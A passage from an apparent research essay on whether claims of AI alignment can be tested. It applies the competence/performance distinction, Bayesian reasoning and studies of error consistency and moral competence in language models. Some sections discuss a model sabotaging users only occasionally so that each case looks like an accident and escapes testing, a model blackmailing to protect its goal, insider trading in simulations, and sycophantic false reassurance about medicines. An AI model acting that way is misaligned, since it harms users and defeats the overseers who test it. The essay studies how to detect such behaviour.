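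where the sum is over all possible planners. We work out how probable the behaviour would be with each planner and weight the result by how probable that planner is. Without the weights P(p), the left-hand side is undefined. A developer who says only that the assistant aims to protect people, and that something might interfere, hasn't given any result a probability.

Suppose that the developer and the critic do commit themselves before the test. The developer says that the assistant is aligned and will give wrong answers in 2% of long conversations. The critic says that it wants to please and will give them in 20%. (Both figures are invented.) If each conversation has the same error rate *r* and doesn't affect the others, the probability of exactly 10 wrong answers in 100 is

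P(10 wrong) = C × r¹⁰ × (1 − r)⁹⁰

where *C* is the number of ways to choose 10 conversations out of 100. This comes to about 0.0029% for the developer's rate and 0.34% for the critic's. *C* is the same for both, so it cancels out when we compare them:

(0.20 / 0.02)¹⁰ × (0.80 / 0.98)⁹⁰ ≈ 117

Each wrong answer multiplies the odds in the critic's favour by 10, and each correct warning reduces them by about 18%. Together, the 100 answers favour the critic's hypothesis by about 117 to 1. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the developer's hypothesis a probability of less than 1%. The critic may still be wrong, because 10 wrong answers would also be surprising at a rate of 20%. A prediction of 10% would have fit the answers much better than either hypothesis.

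Suppose the developer sees the result and says that long conversations must be more confusing than expected, so the real error rate for an aligned assistant is 20%. The result is then equally probable under both hypotheses, and the ratio falls from 117 to 1. Choosing 10% would help the developer even further, favouring the aligned hypothesis by about 39 to 1.

This freedom also destroys the evidence from good outputs. If the assistant had given only 2 wrong answers, the developer's original prediction of 2% would have beaten the critic's by about 4 million to 1. But if *H* is the hypothesis that the assistant is aligned, then

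P(H) = P(H | good result) × P(good result) + P(H | bad result) × P(bad result)

Our present confidence in *H* must equal the average of our confidence after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Suppose we are 50% confident, and a bad result would leave us at 50% because the developer would explain it away. Then a good result must leave us at 50% too. So a developer who would have excused any number of wrong answers can't use the 90 correct warnings as evidence of alignment.

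If the developer is unsure about the error rate, they could legitimately say before the test that every number of wrong answers from 0 to 100 is equally likely, which gives each a probability of about 1%. This is about three times the probability that the critic's prediction gave to the actual result of 10 wrong answers. But the developer would get much less credit for a good result. If the assistant had given 2 wrong answers, the vague prediction would have assigned that result a probability of 1%, compared with 27% for the prediction of a 2% error rate.

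### Excuses that the theorem doesn't touch

The theorem defeats unrestricted excuses but not specified ones, because its proof requires a planner that can be any function, chosen after the outputs are known. An unrestricted excuse can protect any claim about aims. The critic could use it to argue that the assistant wants to harm people and explain the 90 correct warnings as failed attempts to do so. Definitions of alignment based on what a system is trying to do are especially vulnerable to this, because they concern the reward and not the outputs.

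But the developer can give up some of this freedom by saying before the test, for instance, that the assistant never makes this mistake in conversations of under 20,000 words and makes it in 2% of longer ones. Together with the aim of protecting the user, this claim rules out most policies. One wrong answer in a short conversation would contradict it, and 10 wrong answers in 100 long ones would count heavily against it. This excuse would then have failed, though the developer could still keep the aim and propose a different planner.

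If the excuse survives, the critic can still look for an aim to please that predicts the same outputs. Deciding between the two explanations would then require experiments that separate named factors.

People can decide whether to use the assistant without waiting for the answer. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a system that repeatedly causes harm "cannot be rescued by claims about its internal character". If a 10% rate of wrong answers about dangerous medicines is too high, what the assistant was trying to do doesn't change that.

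## Whether random errors are innocent and systematic errors are not

We could limit the developer's excuse to random errors. People who know better slip now and then, but they don't usually repeat the same slip. So if the health assistant gives a wrong answer once and the right one whenever testers repeat the question, we could call the wrong answer a performance error. If it gives the same wrong answer every time, we would blame its aims. This rule restricts the planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem requires, and testers could apply it without looking inside the network.

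Psychologists have used much the same rule when arguing about whether people are rational. More recently, AI researchers have measured how much of a model's error is random.

### Whether people reason badly or only slip

In the 1970s, Amos Tversky, Daniel Kahneman and other psychologists reported that people often get simple problems in logic and probability wrong. In one well-known problem, four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "If there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other." The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 would break the rule. Few people choose both. *Reason and Rationality* describes a widely discussed interpretation of such results, that ordinary people lack the competence to handle many reasoning tasks.

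In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied that experiments could show people to be irrational. He borrowed the linguists' distinction between competence and performance, and treated mistakes in reasoning as failures of performance. He also held that the standards of good reasoning come from ordinary people's own intuitions. If so, a description of their competence is also a description of correct reasoning, and their competence is faultless by definition. A developer would protect a claim of alignment in much the same way by defining "aligned" as whatever the assistant does when nothing interferes.

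Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, derived a prediction from this defence's account of mistakes. They defined a performance error as a momentary lapse, for example of attention or memory. If everyone reasons correctly apart from such lapses, someone who lapses on the card problem should be no more likely than anyone else to lapse on a different problem. Mistakes on different kinds of problem therefore shouldn't correlate.

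They did correlate. Across eight measures of reasoning, Stanovich and West found correlations of about 0.25 to 0.40. Scores also correlated with results on the SAT, an American university admissions test, among about 180 students in one experiment and 530 in another:

| Measure | Correlation with SAT, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judging logical arguments with unbelievable conclusions | 0.47 | 0.41 |
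| The card problem | 0.39 | Not included |
| Statistical reasoning | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Evaluating arguments | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Detecting whether two things vary together | Not included | 0.24 |
| Bias in testing hypotheses | Not included | −0.22 |
| Judging a decision by how it turned out | Not included | −0.17 |
| Being swayed by how easily things could have gone otherwise | Not included | −0.21 |

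The last three are negative because a high score on them means more bias. Stanovich and West concluded that momentary lapses are a minor cause of bad reasoning. They attributed some of the rest to lasting limits on mental capacity, which they did not count as irrational. But scores on different problems still correlated after they statistically controlled for ability, and they took this to mean that some people reason less rationally than others.

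Commentators in the same journal objected that removing the effect of a test score removes only the abilities that the test measures. One of them cited an experiment in which people solved the same logic problems twice, once with shapes to help them and once without, and reached the same conclusion only 60% of the time. Many of the changed answers could be lapses, although the shapes may have caused some of them. Later work has not settled what separates poor reasoning from low ability. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* reports correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and many reasoning tasks. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, still consider whether rationality and intelligence are distinct an open question.

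The prediction itself is also doubtful, because some people may lapse more often than others. Suppose that everyone knows how to solve two kinds of problem, but half of them lapse at random on 10% of questions and the other half on 40%. If everyone answers four questions of each kind, the numbers of mistakes on the two kinds will have a correlation of about 0.35, which is within the range that Stanovich and West found. They could reply that a lasting tendency to lapse is not momentary. But then a correlation shows only that something lasting makes some people err more than others, and that could be carelessness.

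Stanovich and West refuted the claim that all mistakes are random lapses that everyone is equally prone to. Cohen could give up that claim and still say that carelessness interferes with a sound competence.

### How much of a model's error is random

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI models fail the same way each time or in different ways. They associate consistent failures with pursuing a wrong goal and compare inconsistent ones to industrial accidents. In their example of an accident, an AI system intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

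To measure this, they gave a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much its individual answers scatter around their average. They then defined

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

where the totals are over all the questions in a test. A value of 0 means that the model's errors are the same in every run, and a value of 1 means that they are all inconsistent.

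Hägele and colleagues generally ran each question at least 30 times. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept changes to its objectives. On every task, errors were less consistent when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

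Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the runs on each science question at the median amount of reasoning, and the runs on each software task at the median number of actions. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent. Allowing a model more reasoning, by contrast, slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

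The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that steps towards the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

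### Objections to the study

Critics in an online discussion objected to the word "incoherence" because a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. A very capable model whose few remaining errors were random would count as highly incoherent, even though that wouldn't show it can't pursue a goal. One of the researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researchers also revised their blog post to clarify that they were measuring what a model's errors are like, not how many it makes.

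Another complaint was that the paper emphasized the cases where larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. A researcher replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets. The revised post calls the relationship between size and consistency "inconsistent", which seems fair.

The comparison of long and short runs on the same question drew a different objection. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can make plausible but several that a long argument can. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of the question, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still hold, but it would be a poor guide to how models work. The researchers could test this by checking whether different models spread their answers over the same options when they reason for longer.

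The most important objection here is that bias can come from inability. The smallest networks in the imitation task consistently missed the target because they weren't good enough at following the procedure, and it would be odd to say they had a different goal. The researchers defended their approach by arguing that trends measured in small systems often continue in large ones, and that such measurements are a better guide to future AI than thought experiments. That may be true of the amounts of bias and variance, but it doesn't show whether a given bias comes from a wrong aim or a lack of skill.

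### Why a rare bad act looks random

A little arithmetic shows a further problem. Suppose that a question has only two possible outcomes, which we score as 0 if the model behaves well and 1 if it does something bad. The correct score is 0. If the bad outcome occurs in a proportion *q* of runs, the average score is *q*, so

bias² = (*q* − 0)² = *q*²

The variance of a score that is 1 with probability *q* and 0 otherwise is

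variance = *q*(1 − *q*)

These add up to *q*, so

error-incoherence = *q*(1 − *q*) / *q* = 1 − *q*

For a single question of this kind, error-incoherence therefore depends only on how often the bad act happens. An act that happens in 1% of runs has an error-incoherence of 99%, whether a glitch causes it or a plan. An act that happens in 95% of runs has an error-incoherence of 5%, even if the model is trying hard and simply lacks the skill. (The main results of Hägele and colleagues use a version of the split based on logarithms, which gives different figures. But if a model simply picks one of the two answers, that version also treats a rare bad answer as almost entirely random.)

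With many questions, error-incoherence provides information that the overall error rate doesn't. Two models that each answer 100 questions 100 times can both have a 1% error rate, even if one fails in 1% of its runs on every question and the other always fails on one question and never on the remaining 99.

| | Fails in 1% of runs on every question | Always fails on 1% of questions |
|---|---|---|
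| Bad answers in 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Total squared bias | 0.01 | 1 |
| Total variance | 0.99 | 0 |
| Error-incoherence | 99% | 0% |

The measure separates these models completely, although they fail equally often. For the same reason, the main finding of Hägele and colleagues is less trivial than one critic suggested. The critic argued that harder tasks naturally lead to more mistakes, but on a single question with two outcomes, more frequent mistakes would lower error-incoherence.

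But the difference between the two models doesn't show whether either one's errors are innocent. The model that always fails on a single question may simply be ignorant, having learned a false statement about one medicine from a misprinted reference book, or it may have an aim that only this question brings out. The model that fails occasionally on everything may be unreliable, or it may do harm on purpose once in every hundred runs.

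The health assistant's 10 wrong answers in 100 long conversations could be random or systematic. If the testers ran one conversation 100 times, the assistant's error-incoherence would be 90%. If they ran 100 different conversations, and each would turn out the same way however often they repeated it, the error-incoherence would be zero. The developer and the critic would need to know which test was run before they could apply the rule about random errors.

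### Slips that repeat and aims that rarely show

The rule also excludes the errors that linguists introduced the idea of performance to explain. Chomsky wrote in 1965 that a speaker's errors in applying knowledge of a language may be "random or characteristic". His doubly embedded sentences give nearly every reader trouble, and people say "the key to the cabinets are" mostly because a plural noun is next to the verb. If only random errors could be performance errors, we would have to conclude that these readers and speakers don't know the grammar. Chomsky's critics might welcome that conclusion, but they would need a better argument for it than the regularity of the errors.

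Stanovich and West avoided this difficulty by treating lasting limits on mental capacity separately from lapses. AI systems have such limits too. An assistant that always loses track of the first medicine after 20,000 words would make the same mistake in every conversation longer than that, and its developer could reasonably blame its memory.

The rule also fails in the other direction, because a harmful disposition may lead to harm only rarely. A cashier who steals from the till on one shift in a hundred is still a thief, and the 99 honest shifts don't show that the theft was a mistake. An AI system might have a similar disposition for at least two reasons.

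One possibility is that the model acts badly only under a condition that the testers haven't noticed. In the multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues put ten different sets of solved examples before each question and ran each set three times. Suppose one set led a model to answer wrongly in all three of its runs, and the other 27 runs were correct. Three of the 30 answers would be wrong, so with two possible answers the error-incoherence would be 90%. But anyone who knew which examples the model had seen could predict every answer, so whether the errors count as random depends on what the testers hold fixed.

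The other reason is that acting unpredictably can be a good strategy. As one critic of the study noted, the best way to play some games is to choose at random, and even a skilful player who does so will look inconsistent. An AI system sabotaging its users' work might avoid getting caught by doing so only occasionally, so that each case looked like an accident.

A researcher involved in the study replied to a related worry that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. This is right if it does so in most runs. If it does so in 1% of runs, the formula gives an error-incoherence of 99%. Thirty runs would probably miss it altogether, since the chance of seeing no bad act at all is

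0.99³⁰ ≈ 74%

If an assistant does harm in 1% of a certain kind of conversation, testers would need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. That rate could still matter a great deal, because the assistant would do harm in about 10,000 of every million such conversations.

### What the pattern of errors can establish

Testers can't infer an aim from the pattern of errors, but they can use it to refute particular excuses. Suppose the developer says that the health assistant's wrong answers are flukes, and that every long conversation has the same 10% chance of containing one. Testers can then repeat each of the 100 conversations ten times. If the developer is right, about 35 conversations should go right all ten times, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, and most of the others should go wrong once or twice. The chance that a given conversation goes wrong all ten times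 is one in ten billion. So if the same 10 conversations went wrong every time, the excuse would be false. The developer could still blame a lasting limitation, but would have to explain why it affects those conversations and not the other 90.

If the results fit the developer's prediction, the critic would also have to drop the claim that the assistant always puts pleasing the user first, because such an assistant should not change its answer when nothing about the conversation has changed. The critic could say instead that the wish to please is weak and only sometimes determines the answer. This weaker claim predicts that wrong answers will become more common when the user pushes harder.

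The pattern also helps with repairs. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini to each science question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If the health assistant has an independent 10% chance of error each time, taking the majority of three answers would reduce the error rate to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers would not help with conversations that go wrong every time. It can correct rare wrong answers whether they are glitches or occasional attempts to please, so its success isn't evidence for either explanation. It also helps little when a system acts in the world, because the system can't send an email three times and keep only the majority version.

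The direction of the errors is more informative about the assistant's aims than their consistency. If long conversations confuse the assistant, it should sometimes make mistakes that the user dislikes, such as warning against a safe combination of medicines. If all its mistakes are what the user wanted to hear, the critic's explanation becomes more likely, even if each mistake occurs only once in many runs. Testers could also use Stanovich and West's method to compare several versions of the assistant and see whether those that give more false reassurance about medicines also give more undeserved praise for bad essays. A correlation would suggest a common cause, but that cause might be general unreliability, so the testers would also have to check whether the same versions make more mistakes that please nobody.

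Even errors that consistently lean in one direction can have an innocent explanation. Leaving out a warning may be easier than inventing one, in which case a confused assistant would mostly err on the reassuring side. To test this explanation, testers would need to measure how often the assistant leaves out warnings in equally long conversations with users who would welcome them.

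## Equal standards for good and bad outputs

So far the developer has had to explain only the health assistant's 10 wrong answers. But if circumstances can spoil an answer, they can also produce a good one, so anyone who discounts bad outputs by blaming circumstances should ask whether circumstances also produced the good ones. Patricia Brooks complained that supporters of universal grammar didn't ask this about children's successes.

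A short calculation shows why it matters. Let *k* be the proportion of long conversations in which concern for the user determines the assistant's answer. In those conversations, *s* is the chance that something spoils the warning. In the others, *g* is the chance that the assistant warns the user anyway, perhaps because it has learned to repeat a stock caution whenever somebody names two medicines. Then

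warning rate = *k*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *k*)*g*

The developer assumes that *k* is 100% and *s* is 10%, which gives the observed rate of 90%. But we also get 90% if *k* is 50%, *s* is zero and *g* is 80%, or if *k* is zero and *g* is 90%. A developer who allows for *s* but forgets about *g* will always conclude that *k* is at least 90%.

Testers can estimate *g* by asking about medicines that are safe together, in otherwise identical conversations. If the assistant warns in 80% of these conversations, its 90 correct warnings are much weaker evidence that it recognized the danger and cared about it.

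### Success without competence and failure despite it

Competence and performance can each occur without the other, which psychologists call a double dissociation. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the examples of a student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and one who knows the subject but fails out of anxiety. To avoid assuming that machines know things as people do, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

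The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, used the distinction to ask when a difference between human and machine behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is superficial. Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers now apply the distinction to language models in only one direction, readily pointing out that a good answer doesn't prove competence but rarely considering that a bad answer doesn't prove the lack of it. This is the reverse of the double standard that Brooks found.

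One of their examples concerns a study by Lakretz and colleagues, which found that people were better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with embedded clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, they did as well as people or better, even when the clauses were more deeply embedded. A critic could say, perhaps rightly, that the examples taught the models a skill they had lacked, but would then have to consider whether training had taught the people too.

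Researchers can sometimes find both kinds of dissociation inside a network. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. A network that has only memorized a table of sums answers those correctly and fails on new ones, like the cheating student. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a network can also learn a general method while memorized answers still interfere with it. Its answers to new sums improve when further training removes the memorized answers. Good evidence supports the excuse of interference here, because the researchers identified both the general method and what was interfering with it.

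### Acceptable answers that may be imitation

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) applied the distinction to morality in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature. They define moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them *because of* morally relevant considerations. According to Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments.

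There is a serious possibility that systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, give good answers only by imitation. Most existing tests do little to rule this out, since they mainly check whether models agree with people about carefully prepared cases, as Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar point out in *Beyond Verdicts*. But someone who would dismiss any good answer as imitation is making an untestable claim, as is someone who would excuse any bad answer as a slip. Both sides need to specify what a competent model would do that an imitator might not.

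Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, derived one such prediction. If a model weighs wrongs against each other, its choices should fit some ranking of them and therefore be transitive. If it judges *A* worse than *B* and *B* worse than *C*, it should also judge *A* worse than *C*.

The researchers gave five models pairs of short stories and asked which described the worse wrong. The stories covered seven kinds of wrong, such as physical harm, disloyalty and unfairness, at six levels of severity. Each pair appeared in both orders. That made 12 sets of choices for each model and 60 in all, which the researchers compared with three standards:

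| Standard | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| For every pair, at least half of the choices follow one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| For every pair, at least nine tenths of the choices follow one ranking | 8 of 60 |
| The choices could come from a mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The standard of one half makes it very easy to blame slips, because a model can depart from its ranking almost half the time and still meet it. Even so, 24 sets failed. Wasson and colleagues emphasize how weak and unstable the rankings were, but 36 sets passed, far more than chance would produce. If a coin toss decided which wrong in each pair was worse, a set of seven wrongs would fit a ranking only about once in 400 times.

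The order of the stories is a bigger problem. Reversing it changed the ranking, or whether there was a ranking at all, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some of these changes may have been small, since swapping two neighbouring wrongs is enough to count, but in one case physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad. A developer who says that the reversed order distorted the model's real ranking would need a reason to think that the original order didn't.

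Researchers often average over such differences, and Wasson and colleagues show that this can create a ranking that was never there. With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Presentation | Judges *A* worse than *B* | Judges *B* worse than *C* | Judges *A* worse than *C* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Reversed order | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

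In each order, the majority choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them, but the averages fit the ranking *A*, *B*, *C* perfectly. With the real data, Gemini's averaged choices could have come from a mixture of rankings, although its choices in each of the 12 separate sets could not. Four of the five models appeared to share a ranking that resembled most people's. Averaging makes sense if the model has a hidden ranking and the order of the stories only adds noise, but the test was meant to establish whether this is true.

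Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off and read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word. A model that reasons first might choose more consistently, but even a perfectly consistent model might have ranked the stories by something unrelated to morality.

### Changes that should make no difference

Libert and colleagues looked at decisions instead of comparisons. They placed nine models in three simulated jobs, each ending in a choice between two defensible actions. In one, a model handles sign-ups for a financial company, and a customer asks what data the company collects. The model can answer directly or, as the company prefers, send a link to the privacy policy. The researchers proposed four conditions that any coherent way of deciding should meet:

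- *Stability* (*S*): rewording the situation doesn't change the decision.
- *Monotonicity* (*M*): as the stakes rise, the decision may change, but it doesn't go back and forth.
- *Decisiveness* (*D*): the model doesn't choose differently each time the same situation comes up.
- *Pareto viability* (*P*): when everyone involved prefers one option and the rules allow it, the model takes it.

They ran each model 10,500 times, with five wordings and five levels of stakes for each job, and combined its scores:

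competence score = (*S* × *M* × *D* × *P*)^¼

Because the scores are multiplied, a zero on any condition makes the total zero. The models' average scores over the three jobs ranged from 0.53 to 0.75. Doing well at one job didn't mean doing well at another, as Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 when deciding whether to intervene in a chemical spill and 0.21 at the financial company. Rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the change was more than 50 points in at least one job.

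Libert and colleagues suggest that the wording may disturb a hidden policy, or that there may be no policy apart from these shifting decisions. They admit that their data fit both explanations, which leaves the same dispute over competence. They expect training for consistency to be a good remedy only if there is a hidden policy. But if such training worked, a critic could say that it had created a policy rather than uncovered one.

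Three scripted situations are not enough to support their suggestion that such agents are not yet the kind of thing that can be aligned. The high scores also need as much scrutiny as the low ones. In the chemical spill scenario, several smaller models scored very well by doing what an engineer in the story asked, however high the stakes, and changing course when the right choice was clear. This behaviour is consistent, but a habit of obeying the engineer unless told there is no need would also produce it.

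Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. The models then saw the same cases with distractions that shouldn't matter, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or somebody else's chat history. They used a separate program to turn the listed features into strings of numbers and measured how similar the lists were, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

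The models often listed more or fewer features when there were distractions, but the average similarity stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases had an average similarity of about 0.61, so the models were clearly responding to the particular case. A much smaller model sometimes scored no better than the unrelated lists, so the measure can detect failure. Without a figure for how similar two lists are when nothing about the case has changed, it is hard to tell whether 0.80 means that the distractions had no effect or that they did some damage.

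Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass by listing the same sort of generic considerations every time. They also can't rule out that the changes in the number of features reflected moral changes too subtle for their measure.

Their result contrasts with an earlier one from some of the same researchers. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), nearly 600 people compared answers to 12 new cases that contained irrelevant detail, and rated three of six models significantly worse than ordinary people at identifying what mattered morally. The researchers gave the humans an advantage by using the best human answer to each case but each model's first answer. That can't fully explain the result, because all six models had done at least as well as people on familiar cases under the same procedure. The two results may both be correct, since the newer study used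 newer models and did not test whether the features they listed were the right ones.

### Whether the response format explains poor scores

A developer whose model does badly on a moral test can blame the test. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, blame MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which philosophers listed the points a good answer should cover. Even the best models covered only about 60–75% of these points in ordinary answers.

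Zhu and Lazar argue that no single answer would include every relevant consideration, and that the models had a different task from the philosophers. They therefore asked models to write their own lists of considerations for 100 dilemmas. Another AI model judged how much of each philosopher's list the models' lists covered.

| Model | Covered by its own list | Covered by its ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
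| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

Zhu and Lazar's explanation is more than an excuse because they specified an interfering factor, changed it and measured the result. If the models' lists had covered only 70% of the points, that would have counted against their explanation.

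The small models make the result harder to interpret, however. In ordinary answers they were well behind the large ones, but when the models wrote lists, the gap almost disappeared. Perhaps even small models can identify most of what matters morally but are bad at putting it into an answer. Or perhaps a long list of sensible considerations covers most of what any philosopher would write on any dilemma. Comparing the models' lists with the philosophers' lists for *different* dilemmas, as Kilov and colleagues did to find their figure for unrelated cases, could show which explanation is right. If a list written for the wrong dilemma still covered 70% of the points, 89% for the right one would be much less impressive.

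Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' points were too specific by MoReBench's own rules. They had AI models rewrite 44% of them, and the average score of 13 models' ordinary answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The increase supports the complaint about the test, but looser criteria would raise almost anyone's score. An even-handed revision would also involve checking for points so general that nearly any answer covers them.

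Zhu and Lazar tested the claim that models know more than their ordinary answers show, and the results supported it fairly well. They tested less directly whether the format causes the poor answers. They accept that writing a list shows knowledge, while a good answer also requires organizing that knowledge. A more direct test would ask for an ordinary answer that covers every important consideration. If coverage hardly improved, the models' difficulty would lie in writing the answer, not in understanding what the testers wanted. The study also had no ordinary answers written by people for comparison, so nobody knows whether 70% is a poor score by human standards.

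### The same rule for accusers

Critics can misuse the distinction as easily as developers. Some researchers suspect that AI systems are scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that people don't want them to have. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues object to inferring this from anecdotes. A critic who treats one alarming transcript as evidence of a system's real aims, and all its good behaviour as pretence, makes the same mistake as a developer who treats the good outputs as evidence of its real aims and dismisses the bad ones as errors.

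People are also quick to see intentions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people watched triangles and circles move and reported seeing pursuit, fear and escape. A system that writes fluent sentences about its plans gives people much more material from which to infer intentions.

Bad behaviour can also depend heavily on circumstances. Libert and colleagues report that rewording a scenario can change how often a model engages in illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points. In a similar test, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs when the researchers minimized the randomness in its choice of words, and in 53.3% when they allowed more randomness. A critic could pick a shocking transcript from the higher setting and a developer could pick a reassuring one from the lower, but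 neither would be representative. Three other models refused to break the rules at every setting.

A single transcript can still refute the claim that a system *never* does something, and it can show that a danger deserves attention. But to show that the agent was scheming, the critic needs to predict when it will misbehave. For example, a model that blackmails someone to protect its goal should blackmail much less often once nothing threatens that goal. Libert and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing an explicit conflict over goals had *less* effect on blackmail than calling the agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name. This result counts against the simplest explanation, that the model was protecting its goal, although the blackmail could still do harm.

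### Good judgment and the disposition to act

Aligned competence could mean knowing what is wanted, being able to do it, or being disposed to do it. The tests of moral competence mostly measure knowledge and judgment, such as which wrong is worse, what matters in a case, and what a good answer should mention. Libert and colleagues come closer to testing a disposition by requiring models to act, but each decision came at the end of a scripted story.

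Giving a good moral analysis doesn't show that an assistant is disposed to act on it. Someone who asks for an analysis usually wants a good one, so even an assistant that aims only to please will try to provide it. Unlike the long conversations about medicines, a test that asks for moral opinions never makes the assistant choose between pleasing the user and protecting them. Kilov and colleagues accept that analysing cases well in writing doesn't show moral competence in practice, though they think it could give developers something to build on in training.

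The results also suggest that identifying the right moral features may not be enough to determine what a model does. When irrelevant details changed, models mostly listed the same moral features, but their decisions in the simulated jobs sometimes reversed. This contrast is only suggestive because the results come from different experiments with different tasks.

Testers could study both in the same conversations. They could pause copies of the health assistant's 100 long conversations just before it answers and ask the assistant what matters most in the situation. If it mentions the dangerous combination in the 90 conversations where it goes on to warn the user but not in the other 10, the developer's claim that it gets confused becomes more plausible. If it mentions the danger in all 100, the developer can no longer say that the assistant had lost track of it.

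## Conditions that make an excuse testable

Linguists tested some performance explanations successfully because they had specified what was interfering and had other evidence for it. An AI developer can make an excuse testable in much the same way, by accepting five conditions:

1. The developer names the interfering factor, and says how large its effect should be, before the test.
2. There is evidence for the factor apart from the failure that it excuses.
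3. Removing the factor restores the right answer, and adding it elsewhere produces the error.
4. The developer sets a limit, weighted by harm, beyond which they will stop calling the system aligned.
5. Repeated repairs to the excuse count against the claim of alignment unless they predict something new.

The same conditions apply to a critic who explains away good answers.

### Naming the factor before the test

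Philosophers of science know this problem from laws that hold only "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. For example, if demand for a product rises and supply doesn't, the price goes up, other things being equal. Marc Lange described the problem as a dilemma. The law is false without the qualification, because a natural disaster or a panic can keep the price down, but adding the qualification seems to reduce the law to the claim that the price rises unless it doesn't. The claim "The assistant protects its users unless something interferes" faces the same dilemma.

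Earman and Roberts (1999) argue in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that scientists should be able to say what a law claims before they test it. Otherwise a scientific community could quietly change what counts as interference as new data came in. Agreement among experts isn't enough, since astrologers could also say that only a trained astrologer knows when someone's time of birth determines their personality.

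So the developer of the health assistant should write down in advance both the condition and the size of its effect, for example that conversations of over 20,000 words raise the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 10%. A developer who says only that length makes errors more common could claim success after even a tiny increase.

The obvious objection is that nobody can list everything that might interfere. Birds can fly, other things being equal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) points out that the list of things that could stop a bird from flying is potentially endless. Lange thinks that people can understand a qualification without a complete list. His example in *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* is that only aristocrats became officers in the eighteenth-century British navy, except when someone was an aristocrat's protégé, there was fraud,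 the person had been especially gallant as an ordinary sailor, "or something like that". Although this list is incomplete, readers can tell that having red hair wouldn't be another exception.

Physicists can sometimes exclude all interference at once. As Earman and Roberts explain, an astronomer can say that the total force on a planet equals the force of gravity, which rules out magnetism, friction and every other influence. Nobody has a theory of AI assistants that would let a developer do this. But a developer can make a testable prediction without a complete list of interfering factors. They only have to name the factors they will use as excuses in this test and limit the effect of all others, for instance by predicting that unlisted causes will spoil at most 1 answer in 100. If unlisted causes seem to have spoiled 10 in 100, the prediction was wrong.

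### Evidence apart from the failure

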